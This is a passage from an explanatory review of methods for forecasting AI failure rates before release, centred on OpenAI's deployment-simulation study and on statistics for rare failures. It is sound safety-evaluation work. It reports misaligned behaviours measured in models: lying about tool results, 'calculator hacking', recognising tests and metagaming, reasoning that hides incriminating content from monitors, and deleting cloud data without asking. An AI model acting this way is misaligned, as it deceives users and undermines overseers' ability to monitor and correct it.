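| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
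| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

The study used only de-identified conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attached files, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. The real rates used to check the forecasts have the same gaps, so a forecast could match the measured rate perfectly and still be wrong for a business that sends documents through the API. The customer service company would get a better forecast by replaying its own logs.

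The forecasts covered 20 categories of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the simulated and real replies.

### Predicting which failures will become more common

Before a release, a developer most needs to know which failures will increase. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They could compare the two methods in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of forbidden content at three launches. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

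Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism. None of the four models failed any of the extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change at each launch, which the paper counts as wrong. With extremism left out, simulation was right about 9 of the 10 large changes and the difficult prompts about 7. Across changes of all sizes, simulation was right about 17 of 24 and the difficult prompts about 16. The ties still matter, because extremist content became more common at two of the three launches and the difficult prompts missed both increases. But the simulation's predictions about extremism were fragile. Its rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 replies, and each simulation had about 200,000 replies, so each prediction depended on roughly one case.

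Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the only launch for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The forecasts from simulation were right for all four, and those from the difficult prompts were right for two. The forum announcement, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the 92% (12 of 13) as a result of the GPT-5.4 study, although most of those 13 forecasts were retrospective. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the same percentage after describing all 20 categories, but the figure for large changes across all 20 was 84%.

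### Comparison with assuming that nothing will change

Williams and colleagues also preregistered their main hypotheses, which means that they publicly recorded them and the planned tests in advance. The first was that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates, in cases per 100,000 replies:

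| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

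Simulation was closer to the real rate than the assumption of no change from the previous model in 11 of the 20 categories. The published rates imply a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both methods. The no-change assumption's largest error was a factor of about 5, for extremism. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates over all three launches, on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would correlate well on this scale, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

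The preregistered test scored each forecast p against the measured rate θ with the loss

−(θ log p + (1 − θ) log(1 − p)),

which is lowest when p equals θ. An error by a given factor costs more when the failure is common, so a few categories decided the result. Simulation's success on lying about tools almost exactly offset its poor forecast for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then put it clearly behind. Without calculator hacking, it would still have been slightly behind.

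Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. In 8 of them, simulation came closer to the actual rate than assuming no change did. This selection favours simulation, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times in all 11. In the other nine categories, assuming no change is always wrong by less than that, and simulation was closer in only three. Nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. Simulation is more useful as a warning, since it picked up the tripling in lies about tools, while a forecast based on last year's rates can never predict a change.

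The test of the second hypothesis compared simulated rates with rates predicted from the difficult prompts. The researchers made those predictions by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and some of the predictions were poor. For help with non-violent crime, the predicted rate was 0.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 11.4. Simulation was closer to the real rate in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047.

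Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this result isn't confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in the predictions from the difficult prompts and a wrongly copied rate for GPT-5.2. Both mistakes had favoured simulation, and the p-value before the corrections was 0.006. The forecasts also date from 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The team had filed an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, but replaced it because they had since made the replay more realistic. The March forecasts supported neither hypothesis (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

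### Changed conversations and imperfect replay

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations change or because the replay differs from the real product. Once X is in use, the developer can separate the two by replaying X's own conversations with X:

r(X→Y)/r(X) = [r(X→Y)/r(X→X)] × [r(X→X)/r(X)].

The first bracket is coverage error, the difference in rates when the same model answers different conversations under the same replay conditions. The second is measurement error, the difference between the rate in the replay and the rate in the product, with the same model and the same source of conversations. The two errors can partly cancel. If older conversations make a forecast 20% too low and the replay makes it 50% too high, the forecast is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the actual rate, or 20% too high.

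For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from imperfect replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least 8. Chance does not plausibly explain the error, because the forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies, and the upper end of a 95% interval based on that count is only about 4.4 per 100,000.

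Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the finding good news, because making a replay more realistic should be easier than predicting how users will change. That optimism seems reasonable for a series of similar models released a few months apart. The finding is weaker evidence about a model with new abilities, which might attract different users.

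Comparing two simulations can remove some of the replay's error. If the replay distorts the old and new models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels in r(X→Y)/r(Y→Y), and the developer can multiply the old model's real rate by this ratio to forecast the new model's. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations gave 37.6 cases per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 3% lower than GPT-5.2's, which implies a forecast of 54.4. This is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the same correction would have moved the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real rate of 110.2, so the replay evidently doesn't distort every model's rate by the same factor.

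### Changes in what users ask

The conversations used to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour ran from mid-December to the end of January, but the forecasts were checked against two weeks in March. Anthropic's studies of its traffic found that coursework and personal use can change noticeably over a winter. Williams and colleagues chose a long window to cover more kinds of conversation and reduce seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

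They based this on the week-to-week variation in failure rates. For the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The difference between models was larger only for the categories that changed most. OpenAI also altered ChatGPT's hidden instructions during these periods, so changes in users' requests explain only part of the variation.

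Replaying recent conversations can't show how a model will handle requests that users have not yet had a reason to make. If the customer service company lets its chatbot issue refunds for the first time, last month's conversations contain no case in which the chatbot could have refunded the wrong person. To test for that mistake, the company needs to write prompts for the new feature or try it with a few customers first.

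A related weakness of replaying a single reply is that the earlier replies came from the old model, and the user was responding to them. If the new model encourages users to depend on it a little more with each reply, the replay won't show that effect building up, because the new model adds only one reply to a conversation that the old model has kept within bounds. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. Their forecast for encouragement of emotional reliance was one of the poorer ones. They forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, but the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1, and the published results don't establish why.

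### Errors in the shared graders

The forecast and the check use the same graders, so agreement between them doesn't show that either rate is correct. Because real failures are so rare, even a few false alarms can distort both rates. Suppose a grader catches every real failure but also flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, the forecast and the check will both be 15, and two thirds of the flagged replies will be harmless. If the true rate then doubles to 10, the measured rate rises only to 20, an increase of a third.

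According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in checks for fabricated facts, and may do so more often for one model than another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

Forecasts from different releases may not be comparable. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the July simulations showed no statistically significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the apparent sixfold improvement probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

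For misaligned behaviour, the graders also read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). For example, they count a fabricated fact when the reasoning treats a claim as false but the reply presents it as true. If a later model writes down less of what it is doing, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour could fall even if its behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's lead authors, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, Transformer reported.

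### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Replay should reduce the effect of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the user's messages are real. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write replies in three settings: real conversations, replays of real conversations, and conventional evaluations. They gave the complete records to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", their term for any thoughts about how its work would be monitored or graded.

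| Material | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Evaluations of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Evaluations of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Evaluations of capability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious format cues, such as an exam question or a request for a file named "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

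These mistakes affect the earlier formula for bias, which assumed that a model never takes a real user for a tester. Let q_t be the share of test prompts that the model takes for tests, and q_d the share of deployment prompts that it takes for tests. With f₁ and f₀ as before for its failure rates when it does and doesn't think it is in a test,

bias = (q_t − q_d)(f₁ − f₀).

In the earlier dishonesty example, f₁ was 0.5% and f₀ was 2%. If the detector's labels matched the model's beliefs, a conventional evaluation would understate the rate of dishonest answers by about 1.4 percentage points, while a replay would be off by less than 0.01 points.

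The labels may not match those beliefs. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. Similar overall rates also don't show that the model is suspicious of the same conversations. The failures being forecast often occur a few times in 100,000 replies, so a small group of conversations that the model treats differently could affect the result.

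The model reasoned about alignment tests less often in the replay than in real use. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion attributes this to tools. The model sometimes suspects a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last read it, and the commenter thinks this happened less often in replays without simulated tools. If so, the replay was missing some of these situations, which occur in the real product.

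The results apply to GPT-5.2, which is now several releases old. Transformer reports that references to being evaluated appear much more often in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a model like Astra before assuming that it treats replays as real conversations.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Conversations with coding agents are harder to replay, because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other systems. A developer can rarely restore all those files and systems to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

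Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool might have given. They tested it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, all from cases where they had a complete copy of the code, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of what happened originally, so that the same command can get the same response, including any errors
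- a copy of the code from that time, in which it can run commands safely
- a searchable collection of earlier commands and responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared two continuations of the same opening, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

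This shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the simulations from real ones, but a stronger model might. The researchers also took turns improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds. GPT-5.4 filled both roles, so the two could share blind spots. In OpenAI's later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, that model was the judge and picked the simulated version 42% of the time. It may have been a better judge, or the new agent may have departed further from the original record, making that record less useful to the simulator.

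A simulation can also look realistic without producing the right failure rates. OpenAI therefore replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones, just about within the error bars. This is more direct evidence that the simulator works, but it covers only employees' tasks with complete code, and customers may use the agent differently.

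### Forecasts for later releases

The last of the five steps, checking forecasts against real use, has proved difficult to keep up. OpenAI changed its simulation software so much after GPT-5.5's release that it could not fairly compare the rates forecast for that model with the rates seen in real use. OpenAI says it will prioritise these checks for future releases.

OpenAI measured the new software's accuracy by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own earlier conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. This check measures only the error that comes from replaying, because both sides of the comparison use the same model's conversations.

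Simulated coding tasks indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI's monitoring found increases of similar size when employees began using the model. The simulation seems to have predicted a real problem, though it was not purely a forecast because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

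OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor still relies on the model's reasoning, as it did for Sol, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favoured Astra, so some of the improvement is probably real.

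### Public conversations and outside evaluators

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

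Predictions based on WildChat, a set of older public conversations, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have less of a given failure, their predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can therefore be used to separate common failures from rare ones, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

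A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), examines the errors more closely and adds two models, o3 and GPT-5, so its figures differ from the paper's. It found that 95% of the forecasts made from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For failures related to work with tools, such as lying about a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task, it reported errors about 37 times as large as those in other categories. But it also gives an average error of only 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes all six of the tool-related ones. The two figures therefore can't come from the same kind of average, and a few extreme cases may account for the 37.

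One would expect larger errors in these categories, given the data. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Few resemble a long task in which a model uses tools. The volunteers may also have avoided subjects they would raise in a private conversation.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. In the paper, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain. With the two added models, the average error rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But errors for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled, presumably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

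Because WildChat is public, researchers can also use it to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned, without giving it a fixed list of failures to look for. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings of these models nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that behaviour in ordinary chats may predict behaviour in more dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts.

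They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same preference. A judge from another developer would be a better test.

The same concern applies to deployment simulation as a whole. OpenAI's researchers developed the method, ran the graders and measured the real rates used to check the forecasts. They deserve credit for preregistering their hypotheses, publishing the one that failed and correcting mistakes that had favoured their method. Readers can recalculate the comparisons from the published rates, but they can't check those rates without access to the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to compare public datasets with their private traffic, so that outsiders know how far to trust the datasets. An auditor could test more of the method by running its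 own graders on a random sample of the private conversations, within the company's systems and privacy rules.

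## Rare and severe failures

A replay of 200,000 conversations can measure a failure that occurs 50 times in every 100,000 replies, but it will probably contain no example of a much rarer one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Such a failure has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million conversations, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handled a billion conversations daily. Tests for failures this rare usually find none, so evaluators need to know how much they can conclude from a result of zero.

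### The rule of three

Suppose the customer service company draws n requests at random from its traffic and the model handles all of them without a certain failure. If the failure rate is p, each request passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

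p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a model fails on none of 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or one failure in 333 requests. If it had failed once, the bound would be about 0.47%.

By the same equation, an evaluator needs about 3/p prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs with probability p. For a failure that occurs once in a million requests, that is 3 million prompts. The number of prompts matters more here than it does for an average score, because using a hundred times as many makes the standard error of an average ten times smaller but makes the upper bound on the failure rate from a test with no failures a hundred times smaller.

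The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient in their series of operations had died or suffered complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such claims to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters in AI tests too. If a grader catches only a share d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(d·n), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the company's bound to 0.6%.

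Drug regulators also use the rule for side effects that did not occur in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against calculating a side effect's frequency from the reports people send in after a drug's release. The same caution applies to a company that uses complaints to estimate how often its chatbot fails.

### Upper bounds and best estimates

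An upper bound can be far above any sensible estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's, although nothing suggests it is more dangerous.

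Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed before seeing the data. Their prior has a mean equal to the old agent's risk and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%. An AI developer could start from the failure rate of its previous model, if it has reason to think the new model is similar.

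When a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, two priors that statisticians commonly use to express ignorance give mean failure rates of 0.10% and 0.05%. Winkler and colleagues accept this sensitivity and argue that it makes careful use of existing knowledge more important.

They also show that using a cautious upper bound on an error rate can lead to a less cautious decision. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. They calculated a 1.8% chance that the child had the disorder when they used the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance when they used their best estimate of that rate. Someone who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for an AI monitoring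 system could likewise dismiss a real alarm too easily.

### What the bound leaves out

The 3/n bound applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew the prompts. Suppose the company's sampling frame omits 1% of its traffic. If the company tests 3 million random prompts from the other 99% and finds no failures, it can be confident that the failure rate in that part is below about one in a million. But the model could fail on every omitted request, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1%, which is 10,000 times the bound for the tested part.

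The same calculation works for any prompt set that omits a share W of traffic. With no information about the omitted requests, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is

(1 − W) × 3/n + W.

More prompts reduce only the first term.

### How strongly a clean result favours safety

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to measure the strength of a clean result. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Kaur compares a failure rate p with a rate half as high, because developers often claim to have halved a failure rate. The probability of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the second, so a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of

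[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

For a set the size of AdvBench, with 520 prompts, Kaur's results imply the following factors:

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours the lower rate by 13.7 | Favours the lower rate by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Favours the lower rate by 3.7 | Favours the lower rate by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours the lower rate by 1.3 | Favours the higher rate by 1.5 |
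| 0.01% and 0.005% | Favours the lower rate by 1.03 | Favours the higher rate by 1.95 |

If a model passes all 520 prompts, someone who thought failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should now consider the lower rate about 14 times as likely as the higher one. But the same result barely helps to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, because it is common at both rates. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing every prompt.

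With 520 prompts, a single failure tells us more than a clean result when the failure rate is below about 0.13%. Kaur says that above this rate a clean result can outweigh a single failure, which could wrongly suggest that the two results point in opposite directions. At a rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five failures, so seeing one or none would favour a lower rate, though none would be stronger evidence.

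The factors also depend on which failure rates the evaluator compares. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and the other never fails, a clean result on 520 prompts is 186 times as likely from the model that never fails, and one genuine failure rules that model out.

Kaur also calculates how many prompts a test needs:

| Failure rate | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Clean prompts that favour half the rate by a factor of 10 |
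|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that a developer can feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts, and concludes that clean results cannot provide strong evidence about failures much rarer than one in 10,000. The 100,000-prompt limit is too low for ordinary chat with automated graders, since OpenAI's replays were at least twice as large. It seems more realistic for long tasks or for replies that experts have to check.

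All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. If 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten variants each, and a model either passes or fails all ten variants of a template, the test has only 52 independent results. The factor of 13.7 in the table then falls to 1.3. If the correlation between variants were only 0.1, the factor would be about 6 under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for grouped prompts.

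When a test samples several responses to each prompt, the number of prompts that led to a failure does not show how often the model fails. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an old model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot estimate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

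### Oversampling risky requests and correcting for it

A developer who knows roughly which kinds of request lead to failures can test those kinds much more heavily. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 requests, and 90% of these failures come from a high-risk slice that makes up 0.1% of traffic. The developer tests 10,000 random requests from the slice and 10,000 from the rest.

| | High-risk slice | Rest of traffic |
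|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| True failure rate | 0.9% | About 0.0001% |
| Failures expected in 10,000 prompts | 90 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to the overall rate, per 100,000 requests | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The company will see about 90 failures in the slice. To correct for the oversampling, it multiplies the slice's failure rate by the slice's share of traffic: 0.9% × 0.1% = 0.9 failures per 100,000 requests. The standard error is only about 0.09. A random sample of 20,000 requests would have had an 82% chance of containing no failures.

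Failures in the rest of the traffic are harder to rule out. If none of its 10,000 test prompts produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per 100,000 requests, thirty times the true overall rate. The company has good evidence that the overall rate is at least 0.7 per 100,000, but it can't exclude a rate of about 31. It would need about 330,000 prompts without a failure to lower the bound for the rest of the traffic to the slice's contribution.

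A single failure in the sample from the rest of the traffic would raise the overall estimate from 0.9 to about 11 per 100,000, because each result there represents a ten-thousandth of nearly all the traffic. In this example there is only a 1% chance of that. The estimate is still unbiased over many repetitions, but it will be slightly too low in most of them and much too high in a few.

The correction requires the company to know the slice's share of traffic. If the true share were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the slice would contribute twice as many failures as the company thought. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of oversampling for future deployment simulations, but they haven't yet tested whether it would find failures too rare for an ordinary replay to catch.

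### Rare replies to the same request

Failures can also be rare because the model usually answers a given request safely but occasionally does not. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 openly harmful requests, sampling 10,000 replies to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

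These counts require a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful reply even if the model had answered all of them safely. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was wrong less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

Sampling thousands of replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which applies the idea of oversampling with correction to replies. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often. They then weight each of the copy's replies by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of reply x under the original and the copy, and h(x) equal to 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

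(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the copy produces harmful replies 10% of the time, and is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each one. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The original's estimated failure rate is therefore 50/(500 × 1,000), or one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, it would take about 10,000 replies to find one such failure.

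In the paper's tests, the method's estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it couldn't check the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

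In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object that estimates like these come with no guarantee of accuracy. Importance sampling is right on average, but a single estimate can be much too low if the copy rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the original would. Nazeri and colleagues instead search for distinct harmful replies and add up the model's exact probability of writing each one. The search may miss some, so the total may be lower than the true probability of harm, but it can't be higher if the judge classifies the replies correctly. The method can therefore prove that a model's risk is above some limit, but not that the model is safe.

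Both methods need more access to the model than outside testers usually have. They also estimate the risk for one request at a time, and small changes to a request can change that risk enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful reply. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 5 in a trillion, but for the worst of its 25 paraphrases it was 1.5 in 1,000. A developer who precisely estimates the risk of one wording may still know little about how often the model will fail when users word the request differently.

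### Extrapolating to larger deployments

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to use a test of a few hundred queries to predict risks across many thousands. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This measure is useful even when no reply in the test was harmful, because it distinguishes a query with a 1% chance of causing a failure from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

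The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n)),

and assume that for large n the score rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1.7% chance of causing the failure, compared with 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

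To test this, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a harmful answer to each query. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10.

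The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method is therefore better suited to deciding which behaviours need more testing than to certifying that a failure will stay below some rate.

Most of these tests measured the probability of a single harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could replace the single-sentence measure with an estimate that covers many harmful replies.

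Jones and colleagues tested a related forecast on their paraphrases, using a random 30% to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and found that it worked well. But because the split was random, nearly every request had versions in both parts. The test therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts about new kinds of request. The researchers also assume that test and deployment queries have the same distribution, and they never tested extrapolating by more than a factor of 1,000.

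An evaluator can avoid having to sample real requests by defining an artificial distribution of prompts, but the resulting probability applies only to that distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a fixed procedure to turn random numbers into prompts. They then sample in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the most severe results and generating similar ones. If two stages each keep the worst tenth, and 30% of the final sample crosses the chosen severity limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

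Eshra and colleagues could estimate the probability of wastefully long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the procedure that generated the prompts, so the researchers offer them as a common standard for comparing models, not as measures of how often such replies occur in deployment.

### Why stress tests should be unrepresentative

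Stress tests use situations that are much more likely than ordinary traffic to make a model fail, which is the right way to find out whether a severe failure is possible. Once testers have reproduced a failure and confirmed that it is genuine, a developer may reasonably decide to fix it before anyone has estimated how common it is.

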